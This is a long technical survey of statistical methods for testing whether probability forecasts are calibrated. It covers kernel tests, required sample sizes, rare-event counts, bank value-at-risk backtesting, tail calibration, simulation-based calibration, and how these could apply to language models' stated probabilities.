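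According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), parts of the curve outside the consistency band suggest more than noise. That is reasonable for a long stretch but too strong for a short one, because the usual band covers 90% of the simulated curves at each point separately. With ten independent points, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 65% chance of at least one falling outside. Neighbouring points on these curves are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but still more than 10%.

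To get a single p-value, the tester needs one number that summarises the whole curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest the amount by which the Brier score would improve if the curve's frequencies replaced the reports. For the 20 answers at 90%, relabelling them as 70% would improve the score by 0.04. The improvement can't be negative, because the curve is fitted to the same outcomes, and it will usually be positive even for a calibrated forecaster. As with the ECE, the tester therefore has to compare it with simulated values.

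Assuming that the curve never falls makes the method stable, but it also smooths away errors such as the 25 cycles in Chatterjee and Barber's example.

### Comparing similar reports without bins

The kernel calibration error of Widmann and colleagues avoids bins by comparing reports in pairs. For yes-or-no events, the tester computes each report's error, y − p, multiplies the two errors in every pair, and weights each product by how similar the two reports are. A common weight is exp(−|p₁ − p₂|/ν), which is 1 for identical reports and shrinks as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by ν. The statistic is the average of these weighted products.

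If the reports are correct and the outcomes independent, each product averages zero, because one event's deviation doesn't predict the other's. If the model is overconfident around 90%, the deviations there are negative on average, so their products are positive on average. Deviations of opposite sign at 90% and 60% still produce negative products, but these get less weight because the reports are farther apart.

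For the 20 answers at 90%, all the weights are 1. The 91 pairs of right answers each have a product of 0.01, the 15 pairs of wrong answers 0.81, and the 84 mixed pairs −0.09. The average is 5.5/190, or 0.029. The squared gap is 0.04, but it includes some chance variation. The pairwise average removes that variation by never multiplying an error by itself, so its expected value for a calibrated forecaster is zero rather than a positive number that depends on the bins.

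The tester still has to choose ν. When ν is very large, all pairs count equally and the statistic depends almost entirely on the total number of right answers, so it misses errors that cancel out. When ν is very small, only pairs of nearly identical reports count, and the test loses the evidence from a consistent bias spread over many values. Widmann and colleagues set ν from the median distance between predictions.

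For questions with several options, the method compares whole predictions, with one error for each option. Widmann and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of similarity weights including the one above, the true kernel error is zero only if the model's complete distributions are calibrated. Guaranteed limits on the p-value, which make no assumptions about the model, were so loose that tests based on them had little power to detect real miscalibration. Large-sample approximations did much better in their experiments. A tester who keeps the reports fixed can simulate the outcomes instead of using either method.

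The kernel test using all pairs is slow for large sets, because n reports form about n²/2 pairs. Chatterjee and Barber's alternative sorts the reports and multiplies only the errors of neighbours, so there is no ν to choose. They tested it on artificial forecasters for which an event reported at p had probability p − p⁴, with 200 repetitions in each setting. The version based on a large-sample approximation had about as much power as the kernel test using all pairs and was orders of magnitude faster. Their main version assumes that no two reports are equal, which is rarely true of written percentages, but they give an extension for ties.

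No statistic is best against every error. Lane cites a comparison in which researchers deliberately damaged a calibrated classifier, and Spiegelhalter's z gave weaker evidence of the damage than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Other kinds of damage could reverse that order, since z gives almost no weight to errors near 50%. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, compares about 30 tests for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and recommends using several powerful tests together with a calibration plot. But a tester who runs five tests and reports the worst result will reject correct reports too often. The tester can correct for this, as with groups of questions, by using the smallest of the five p-values as the test statistic and simulating its distribution.

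### How many reports a test needs

A test of a model's reports can fail to reject them because they are good or because there are too few of them. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of 20 answers and its true success rate is 80%. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects if 15 or fewer answers are right, so this overconfident model passes 63% of the time. Even if its true rate were 70%, it would pass about a quarter of the time.

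The normal approximation shows how many reports are necessary. Let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the true rate. The threshold for rejection must lie 1.645 standard errors below p₀, so that correct reports fail only 5% of the time. It must also lie 0.842 standard errors above p₁, so that wrong reports fail 80% of the time. Both conditions hold when

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

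With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, this gives (0.830/0.1)², or about 69 reports. Detecting a true rate of 88% takes (0.767/0.02)², or about 1,470 reports. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the error, so an error one fifth as large takes more than twenty times as many reports.

These figures are for the most favourable case, with one stated probability and a test aimed in the right direction. A test for errors of any shape over the whole range needs more data. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) gives an example for forecasts of averages rather than probabilities. In 1,000 simulated samples per scenario, a likelihood-ratio test reliably detected a large miscalibration with more than 10,000 observations, but had only about a 60% chance of detecting a small one with 50,000.

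Readers can therefore conclude little from a pass on a small set unless the tester also states how large an error the test could have detected. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) defines a valid calibration test partly by the smallest error it can detect at each sample size. The faster that error shrinks as the sample grows, the stronger the test. For a particular set of reports, the tester can estimate power by simulating outcomes from deliberately altered probabilities, such as 10 points below each report, and counting how often the test rejects.

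### Showing that miscalibration is small

Even a powerful test can't establish that reports are well calibrated, because it starts by assuming that they are. Lai and colleagues also object that, with a very large sample, the test detects errors too small to matter. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, address both problems by inverting the test. The tester now tries to reject the assumption that the true probability differs from the report by more than some tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, somewhere in the range. If the tester can reject it, they can conclude that the miscalibration is within the tolerance throughout the range.

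When every answer has the same stated probability, a confidence interval is enough to show how large a calibration error the results can rule out. If a model gives 90% to each of 20 answers and gets 18 right, the observed rate matches the stated one, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 99%, so the result is only weak evidence of good calibration. With 900 right out of 1,000, the interval is about 88% to 92%, and the tester can rule out an error much larger than 2 percentage points.

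For reports that vary, Dimitriadis and colleagues construct a band that contains the whole true curve with at least 95% probability. They again assume that the true probability never falls as the report rises. In any run of consecutive reports, ordered from lowest to highest, every event is then at least as likely as the first and at most as likely as the last. The number of events that happen therefore puts an upper limit on the first event's probability and a lower limit on the last's. The upper limit also applies to all events with lower reports, and the lower limit to all events with higher reports. They calculate these limits for every run, using a stricter confidence level to allow for the number of runs, and keep the tightest limits at each point.

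"Honest" in their title means that the band has its stated coverage in samples of any size, not that a forecaster reports what it believes.

They applied the method to predictions of low birth weight, using data on about 3.9 million US births in 2017. They kept one million births for checking and fitted three statistical models to the rest. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three, with p-values of practically zero. For the first model, however, the band contained the diagonal everywhere and was narrow where most predictions lay. When that model predicted a 5% risk, the true risk was between 4.6% and 6.7%. A doctor could use that range, but not the p-value, to decide whether the error matters.

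The bands also showed what was wrong with the other two models. The third was miscalibrated for predictions below 10%, probably the most important range for medical decisions. The method assumes that the true probability never falls as the reported probability rises, in which case a band's upper and lower limits cannot cross. The second model's limits crossed between 0.1% and 2.7%, so the data contradicted the assumption there, and Dimitriadis and colleagues advise caution in reading the rest of that model's band.

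These guarantees make the bands wide. In simulations where the assumption held, the 95% bands covered the true values more than 99.8% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that the method needs at least 5,000 observations to give usefully narrow bands. An evaluation with a few hundred questions could use ordinary confidence intervals if the model states only a few different probabilities, but each interval would be several percentage points wide.

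## How can rare-event probabilities be checked by counting?

Most events that a model rates at 1% do not happen, and neither do most events whose true probability is 0.1%, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 1% report was accurate. A tester can instead pool many 1% reports and count how many of the events happened.

The tester fixes a threshold, such as 2%, before seeing the outcomes and selects every event whose reported probability is at or below it. The sum of those probabilities is the number of events expected to occur. The tester then compares the number that did occur with its distribution under the null model, using simulation or the exact Poisson-binomial calculation. The tester can also include near-certain reports, because an answer with a 99% chance of being right has a 1% chance of being wrong.

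Suppose a model gives each of 500 events a 1% chance. If the reports are right, the expected count is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The probability of 12 or more events is about 0.005, so a count of 12 suggests that the model understates the risk. The probability of no events is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so a count of zero suggests that the model overstates it. With only 100 such events, the probability of none is 0.37, so a count of zero is little evidence against the reports.

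When all the probabilities are small, the chance of seeing a given number of events depends almost entirely on their sum. A set of 400 events at 0.5%, 200 at 1% and 50 at 2% also has an expected count of 5, and its chance of producing no events is again 0.007. This chance is roughly e^(−m), where m is the expected count, so it falls below 5% only when m is at least 3. That takes 300 reports of 1%, or 3,000 reports of 0.1%.

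### Why averages miss errors near zero

If an event's true probability is 1%, a report of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and a report of 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998. The tenfold error makes the score less than 1% worse, but an insurer who relied on the 0.1% report would pay out, on average, ten times what they expected. The same error makes the expected logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, 25% worse, raising it from 0.056 to 0.070.

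A test that compares the Brier score with the score expected if the reports are correct can also miss errors in rare-event probabilities when it pools them with other reports. Suppose a model correctly reports 70% for 500 events, but reports 0.1% for 500 others whose true probability is 1%. About five of the rare events happen, while the model's reports imply 0.5. If the other events turn out as expected, the test's statistic, Spiegelhalter's z, is only about 1.1, because chance variation in the 70% group hides the excess. Counting the rare events separately gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

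The number of cases needed depends on the direction of the error. If the model reports 0.1% and the truth is 1%, about 300 cases give an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, with the tester rejecting the reports if two or more events happen. If the model reports 1% and the truth is 0.1%, the tester needs 473 cases and rejects if there is at most one event. Smaller errors take far more data. Telling a reported 0.1% from a true 0.2% takes roughly 9,000 cases.

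### The backtesting of banks

Banks have the longest practical record of such tests. A bank's 99% value-at-risk (VaR) is the trading loss it estimates it has a 1% chance of exceeding the next day. Each trading day, the bank therefore assigns a 1% probability to a loss larger than its VaR, and it adjusts the VaR rather than the probability. Checking these forecasts against later profits and losses is called backtesting.

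*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) traces the statistical literature back to a 1995 paper by Paul Kupiec, which tested the number of days when the loss exceeded the VaR. If the forecasts are right and these exceedances are independent, the number follows a binomial distribution. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, use the same count over about 250 trading days, with an expected value of 2.5.

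The rules sort the counts into three zones, as Bodnar, Niklasson and Thorsén (2022) describe in *Volatility Sensitive Bayesian Estimation of Portfolio VaR and CVaR*. The green zone ends where the cumulative binomial probability reaches 95%, and the red zone begins at 99.99%. The bank must hold capital equal to a multiple of its VaR, and the zone affects that multiple. The table gives the chance of landing in each zone and the multipliers listed by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*.

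| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | green | 3.00 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | yellow | 3.40–3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | red | 4.00 | 0.02% | 3% |

A bank whose losses exceed its value at risk (VaR) twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of a green result. The test also checks only for understated risk, so a year without exceedances is green. Such a year would be weak evidence of overstated risk anyway, because it happens 8% of the time when the VaR is right.

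One remedy for small counts is to pool them, for example over many assets. But then a VaR that is too high for one asset can offset one that is too low for another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, instead pool counts within overlapping subsets of assets and use the largest deviation in any subset as the test statistic. They choose the subset size so that errors cannot cancel in every subset.

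### Right count, wrong days

Exceedances should also not cluster in time. If a loss beyond the VaR makes another more likely the next day, the bank should have raised its VaR after the first. A test that Peter Christoffersen proposed in 1998 compares the frequency of exceedances on days that follow an exceedance with their frequency on other days. Adding its statistic to the one for the total count gives a joint test.

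Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, applied both tests to confidential daily data from six large US banks. Most of the data run from January 1998 to March 2000. The last column of the table gives the exact binomial probability of a count at or below the observed one, if the 1% probability was right.

| Bank | Days | Expected | Observed | Of these, in August–October 1998 | Probability of so few |
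|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 5.7 | 3 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 581 | 5.8 | 6 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 585 | 5.9 | 3 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 573 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 746 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 586 | 5.9 | 3 | 2 | 0.16 |

Bank 2 had almost exactly the expected number of exceedances, but five of the six came in the three months around Russia's debt default. Using simulated p-values, Berkowitz and O'Brien found significant correlation between exceedances on consecutive days at banks 2 and 3. Their formula for testing the count gave no result for bank 4 because it doesn't work when the count is zero, but the exact probability can still be calculated.

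A longer record can hide the same fault. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, all but one bank had an exceedance rate statistically compatible with 1%. But the banks had almost no exceedances before June 2007 and far too many afterwards, so the test for clustering rejected every bank's forecasts. The banks estimated risk from one to five years of market history, and their VaR rose too slowly when markets became more volatile.

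A bank could get the right count by quoting the same figure every day, taken from the long-run distribution of its losses, like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. But the bank's exceedances would probably cluster. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (Kiriliouk and Zhou, 2024) estimates that extreme daily losses in US share prices from 1961 to 2022 came in groups of about four to six. Passing a test for clustering still doesn't prove that a forecaster used all the available information. *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) shows that a suitable score can separate better-informed VaR forecasts from others that also have the right exceedance rate.

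### What a low count says about motive

The six US banks had 16 exceedances in total, while their forecasts implied 36. At four of them, the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. The six largest Canadian banks were further off, with 2 exceedances in 7,354 trading days against an expected 74 (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008, *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*). The same paper estimated that these banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%.

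Luck can't explain a difference of that size. It leaves several other explanations, and some of them require no intention to mislead:

- The banks' daily profits included fees and commissions, but the VaR covered only changes in the value of their positions. The extra income made exceedances rarer. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's entire average profit, the average exceedance rate rose to about 1%, but the rates of the three most cautious banks hardly changed.
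- Some banks calculated a VaR for each part of their portfolio and added the results, as if the worst days always coincided. For two independent desks with equal, normally distributed profits, the sum is a loss that the bank will exceed on only 0.05% of days. Regulation required simple addition from banks that calculated VaR this way.
- Less experienced banks may have left a margin for error. The three most cautious US banks had less modelling experience and generally simpler models than the others.
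- The regulatory test punishes too many exceedances but not too few.

The last explanation is the only one in which a bank overstates its risk to gain something from the regulator, and it is incomplete. Required capital is a multiple of VaR, so a bank that doubles its VaR doubles its required capital, whereas the worst backtest result raises the multiplier only from 3 to 4. Saving capital is therefore a poor reason to double the VaR, though a bank may also want to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Wang and Deng (2006) suggest in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* that banks also worry about investors and clients, who may see any loss beyond the VaR as a sign of danger.

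The tester can't tell from the count which of these explanations is right, because each of them lowers it, but can rule out some of them by changing the data. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees and commissions, which could make a wrong model pass. Since 2013, the Basel rules have required banks to exclude such income from the test.

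Evidence about motive has to come from how the count changes with the incentive. Begley and colleagues looked for the opposite behaviour, understating risk to save capital, in 497 quarterly records of large banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 exceedances per quarter, close to the expected 0.63, so the total showed no sign of misreporting. But banks short of capital gain most from reporting a low risk, and when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the following quarter.

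Losses that drain a bank's capital might also mean that its risk model has stopped working, which would produce the same pattern without misreporting. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks just above and just below the border between the green and yellow zones. Banks in the yellow zone have already incurred much of the penalty for leaving the green one, so they have less to lose from another exceedance. They had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as the banks just inside the green zone. Clustering could explain part of this difference, since a bank enters the yellow zone by having a bad year, but the study also controlled for earlier exceedances. Its evidence for strategic reporting is fairly strong, and almost none of that evidence comes from the total number of exceedances.

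### Several thresholds at once

Counting the losses beyond a single threshold doesn't show how far beyond it they go. Kratz and colleagues therefore test several thresholds together. With four, the bank forecasts the levels that its daily losses should exceed on 2.5%, 1.875%, 1.25% and 0.625% of days. The tester groups the days by how many of the four thresholds the loss exceeded. If the forecasts are right, 97.5% of days should fall in the group with none and 0.625% in each of the other four. Over 250 days, the expected number of losses beyond the lowest threshold is 6.25, divided equally among those four groups.

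In simulations by Kratz and colleagues, tests with four or more thresholds detected models with the wrong tail much better than the single count did. The chi-squared approximation is doubtful for these tests, as it is for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test on few cases, and Kratz and colleagues recommend a corrected version.

For yes-or-no events, the tester can group the reports into bands by probability and count the events in each band. Suppose a model reports 1% for 450 events, correctly, and 0.1% for 500 others that really have a 1% chance. The reports imply an expected total of 5 events, but the true expected total is 9.5. If the tester checks only the total, at the 5% level, they reject the reports when 10 or more events occur, which happens slightly less than half the time. If they count the 0.1% band separately and reject at three or more events, the chance of detecting the error is about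 88%.

### Tail calibration

When a forecaster states a whole distribution for a quantity such as rainfall, the tester can check how often the quantity exceeds a high threshold and by how much. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) call these the occurrence and severity of excesses.

Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most t. The forecast chance of passing t is then 1 − F(t). For occurrence, the tester divides the observed frequency of outcomes above t by the average of these forecast chances, and the ratio should be close to 1. For severity, the tester takes only the outcomes above t and calculates for each

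Z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

where y is the outcome. Z is the probability that the forecast gave to an excess no larger than the real one, given that there was an excess at all. If the forecast is right, Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by what happens to both measures as t rises towards the largest possible outcome. In practice, the tester has to choose a t low enough to leave some data above it.

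Suppose a forecaster gives an average chance of 2% to more than 50 mm of daily rain over 1,000 days, and it happens on 20 of them. The occurrence ratio is 1. About 10 of the 20 values of Z should be above one half. If 16 are, the forecasts underestimate how heavy the heavy rain is, since the probability of 16 or more would be 0.006 if the forecasts were accurate.

A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. One who doubles the chance of exceeding every high threshold fails the occurrence check but passes the severity check, because the doubling cancels in Z. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster whose stated risk varies from case to case independently of the real risk. This forecaster passes the occurrence check because the average stated chance of exceeding any threshold is correct. But very large outcomes come mostly from cases where the real risk is high, and the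 forecaster can't identify those cases, so the excesses are far larger than forecast.

Similarly, bank 3 in Berkowitz and O'Brien's study had only 3 losses beyond its VaR where 5.9 were expected, which suggests the VaR was cautious. But those losses exceeded the VaR by an average of 3.2 standard deviations of the bank's daily profit, which would be practically impossible if profits were normally distributed.

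Proper scores can't replace these checks. Allen and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, and they show that using several scores together doesn't help.

### Language models' reports of rare events

Few published studies test whether events that language models rate at 1% or less happen that often. This is probably partly because such tests need large samples, since even 3,000 reports of 0.1% imply only three events. Most recent research on rare events and language models is about estimating how likely a model is to produce some harmful output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and proposes proper scores for such small numbers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling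 for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, make sampling more efficient by devoting more of it to partial texts that seem to be heading towards the rare output. In both papers, the probabilities are researchers' estimates about the model, not ones that the model states.

The closest test of models' own reports concerns the upper 10% of their forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for five quantiles of a future quantity. The highest was the value that the quantity should exceed 10% of the time. More capable models gave worse forecasts for simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy across 27 models. When the growth was linear and followed by the same kind of drop, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models extended the exponential growth further,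 which pushed their upper quantiles far above the outcomes. The pattern also appeared in long-range forecasts for 1,339 measles seasons in US states before the vaccine.

This fault was visible with one score but not with another. Merrill and colleagues measured accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. On questions about a simulated strategy game, the correlation between accuracy and capability was −0.42 by this score at the longest range, but +0.45 by the Brier score on matching yes-or-no questions.

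Counting how often outcomes exceed an upper quantile would also miss much of this error, because a quantile twice the outcome and one a million times the outcome both add zero to the count. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s included a mention that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its medians followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

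## What does simulation-based calibration test?

All the tests so far need real outcomes, which are scarce for rare events and slow to arrive for distant ones. In simulation-based calibration (SBC), the tester simulates both the truth and the data, and so can make as many test cases as they like. Statisticians developed SBC to check software for Bayesian inference, but a tester can apply it to anything that takes in data and returns a probability distribution.

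A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity (the parameter) before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data for each possible value of the parameter. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling the result to add up to 1, gives the posterior, the distribution for the parameter after seeing the data. For most realistic models nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so software draws random samples from an approximation. A coding mistake or a poor approximation can make these samples wrong, and the user usually has no correct answer to compare them with.

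Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed the following check.

1. Draw a "true" value of the parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate data from the model, using that value.
3. Give the data to the software and take L draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count the draws that are smaller than the true value. This count is the true value's rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
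5. Repeat many times, with a new true value and new data each time, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the software draws from the exact posterior, all L + 1 ranks are equally likely. Among the simulations that produce a particular set of data, the true values follow the posterior distribution by definition. The L draws follow it too, so the true value is one of L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution and is equally likely to have any rank among them. This holds for every set of data, so it also holds across all the simulations. The same exchangeability argument fixes the error rate when outcomes are simulated from an AI's reports.

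Talts and colleagues prove the theorem by direct calculation. If a fraction p of the posterior lies below the true value, each draw has probability p of being smaller, so the rank follows a binomial distribution. Since p itself is uniform between 0 and 1,

P(rank = r) = L!/(r!(L − r)!) × ∫₀¹ pʳ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ʳ dp = 1/(L + 1).

### A worked example

Let N(m, v) stand for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Suppose the prior for a parameter θ is N(0, 1), and one observation y equals θ plus noise drawn from N(0, 1). The prior and the observation are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and y, and the exact posterior is N(y/2, 1/2).

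A single simulation is weak evidence of whether software computes posteriors correctly. Suppose the true value is 0 and the observation is 2.1. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the software mistakenly used variances of 10 instead of 1, it would give the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.2. The true value would then be only half a standard deviation away, making the wrong posterior look better than the exact one. Talts and colleagues use an example like this to argue for drawing many true values from the whole prior.

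Over many simulations, different mistakes produce different rank histograms. The table gives the share of ranks in the lowest tenth, the middle two tenths and the highest tenth when L is large.

| Computed posterior | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(y/2, 1/2), exact | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| N(y/2, 1/4), too narrow | 18% | 14% | 18% | U |
| N(y/2, 1), too wide | 3.5% | 28% | 3.5% | hump |
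| N(y/2 + 0.5, 1/2), too high | 28% | 16% | 2% | downward slope |
| N(−y/2, 1/2), wrong sign | 28% | 9% | 28% | U |
| N(0, 1), the prior | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |

When the computed posterior is too narrow, the true value often lies above or below nearly all the draws, so the ranks cluster at both ends. When it is too wide, the true value tends to fall near the middle of the draws, so middle ranks become common. When it is too high, most draws exceed the true value, so low ranks become common.

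The histogram's shape suggests what the fault is but doesn't prove it. The posterior with the wrong sign has the right variance but still gives a U because it is centred in the wrong place. Correlated draws can also produce peaks at the ends. Many samplers generate each draw by modifying the previous one, so the draws cluster together, and the true value falls outside the cluster too often even when the sampler is sound. Talts and colleagues recommend keeping only some of the draws, such as every tenth, with the spacing depending on the strength of the correlation.

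A small number of simulations can reveal large errors. If the posterior is correct, about 10 of 100 ranks should fall in the lowest tenth, with a standard deviation of 3. If the reported posterior has half the correct variance, the expected number rises to 18. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations for each bar of the histogram. In their experiments, with 10,000 simulations, a fast approximate method in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, failed badly on the slope of a simple straight-line model, while Stan's slower standard method passed.

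SBC can also find faults in a method of analysis rather than in a program. Villejo, Martino and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Uncertainty Propagation Approaches for Two-Stage Bayesian Spatial Models Using Simulation-Based Calibration*, studied analyses that first estimate a quantity such as humidity across a region and then relate it to disease cases. Treating the first estimate as exact made the final posterior too narrow. Repeating the second stage with many plausible humidity maps corrected this.

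### Passing without using the data

The last row of the table shows a serious problem with SBC. Software that ignores the data and returns the prior gets a flat histogram, because the true value and the draws all come from the prior. Such software is like a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this kind of inference, therefore advises users to test separately whether the posterior is informative.

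In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed that SBC can detect this fault if the tester ranks a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameter. Many statisticians had thought that SBC could never detect it. Suppose the software returns the prior in the normal example. The true value exceeds a random draw two thirds of the time when y is positive, but only one third of the time when y is negative, so the two errors cancel in the overall histogram. If the tester reverses the ranks whenever y is negative, the errors add up instead.

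Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood as a general-purpose choice. For each simulated data set, the tester calculates how probable the data are under the true value and under each draw, and ranks those probabilities instead of the parameter values. In the normal example, this ranks the values by their distance from y. The true value is closer to y than a random draw half the time if the draws come from the exact posterior, and 70% of the time if they come from the prior.

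In a model with two parameters and three observations, checking the likelihood revealed within a few simulations when the computed posterior was just the prior. When the software ignored only one of the three observations, detection took about 20 simulations. With 20 observations and one ignored, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although checking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. Checking the likelihood also detected posteriors that had the correct distribution for each parameter but the wrong correlation between them.

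For any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity would reveal the error. Modrák and colleagues prove this by constructing one, the ratio of the exact posterior density to the computed one. But a tester who could calculate that ratio would not need SBC, so in practice testers have to guess which quantities to try. The likelihood is a good guess but not always the best. In a case adapted from a discussion among Stan users, the ranks of a single parameter revealed a wrong exponent in a formula sooner than the ranks of the likelihood did.

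### Agreement with a model

SBC draws its true values from the prior and its data from the likelihood, so it can only check whether a computation agrees with the model it is supposed to implement. Suppose the model's prior is N(0, 1) and the software correctly computes the posterior N(y/2, 1/2), but the parameters in practice follow N(3, 1). The histogram is still flat, because the tester draws true values from N(0, 1). In real use, the posterior mean should be (y + 3)/2, so every reported mean is 1.5 too low, or about two posterior standard deviations.

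This gap between simulator and reality is a large practical concern in neural simulation-based inference, where researchers train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to produce a posterior for new data. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) corrects such networks using a small set of real observations with known parameters, which provide information that more simulation could not.

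A pass also applies only to the average over the prior, so the posterior may still be wrong for some kinds of data if errors for other data cancel those errors out. If the histogram is not flat, the simulator, the model as coded in the software and the algorithm do not all agree, but the ranks alone don't show which is at fault.

### A test for any learning procedure

The ranking step does not require the distribution to come from Bayes' rule. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2022) defines a learning procedure as anything that takes an initial distribution and a data set and returns a new distribution. The tester repeatedly draws a true value from the initial distribution, simulates data, runs the procedure, and records the fraction of the resulting distribution that lies below the true value. If the procedure is calibrated, these fractions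 are uniform between 0 and 1. This is SBC with exact fractions in place of ranks, and it treats the procedure as a black box. The paper's definition of calibration requires uniform fractions for essentially every one-dimensional function of the parameter, but a given test can check only a few of these functions.

Cockayne and colleagues also define a weaker form of calibration, which requires only that the output distributions average out to the initial one. It is easier to test, since one draw from each output is enough. But the procedure with the wrong sign passes this test, because positive and negative observations are equally common and its mistakes average out. SBC is the better test here, since the procedure's U-shaped histogram reveals the error.

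Even the stronger kind of calibration does not require a procedure to use all its data. A procedure that throws away half of the observations and reasons correctly from the rest is calibrated. Cockayne and colleagues give an example from approximate Bayesian computation, a method for models whose likelihood nobody can calculate. The method simulates data from many parameter values and keeps the values whose data come within some tolerance of the real data. It is calibrated at zero tolerance, where it makes full use of the summaries by which it compares data sets. It is also calibrated at infinite tolerance, because it keeps every value and returns the prior. In between, it generally is not. With 10,000 simulated cases, their rank test rejected calibration at all but the two largest of the ten tolerances they tried, which were the least informative.

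### What it would take to test an AI's reports

An AI system that reports probability distributions is a learning procedure in this sense, and a tester could run SBC on it without access to its internals. The tester needs a simulator to supply the true values and must give the AI the prior and the likelihood along with the data. An AI that chose its own prior could reason perfectly and still fail. Talts and colleagues produced this failure deliberately by drawing the true slopes of a straight-line model from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting the model with a standard deviation of 1. The computation was sound, but the histogram was U-shaped, as if the software had been overconfident.

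The AI also has to report a full distribution rather than a best guess or a single interval. Instead of supplying random draws, it can state the nine values that divide its distribution into ten equally likely parts. The true value should then fall in each part a tenth of the time.

For a yes-or-no event, a single probability specifies the full distribution. Most of the draws are tied with the true value, but Modrák and colleagues showed that SBC still works if the tester breaks ties at random. Suppose the AI reports 80% and the tester takes 100 draws from that report, so about 80 are "yes". The tester ranks the true value at random among the "yes" draws at the top if the event happens, and among the "no" draws at the bottom if it doesn't. The ranks are uniform only if the event happens 80% of the time. With a mixture of reports and many draws, the ranks are uniform exactly when the reports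 are calibrated. For such events, SBC therefore checks the same property as the earlier tests, but on simulated cases.

SBC takes more work, however, because the AI must give a new answer for every simulated data set, preferably in a separate conversation so that earlier cases don't influence later ones.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run SBC on the distributions that a language model itself reports. Several have used it on something nearby:

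- *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a statistical model to the decisions of language models. Its SBC, with 999 simulations, checks the researchers' inference about those decisions.
- In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a language model proposes simulators and a neural network infers their parameters. SBC on 200 cases tests the network.
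- *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses calibration checks to find faults in statistical programs that language models have written. The thing under test is the program, which may run without errors and still give wrong probabilities.

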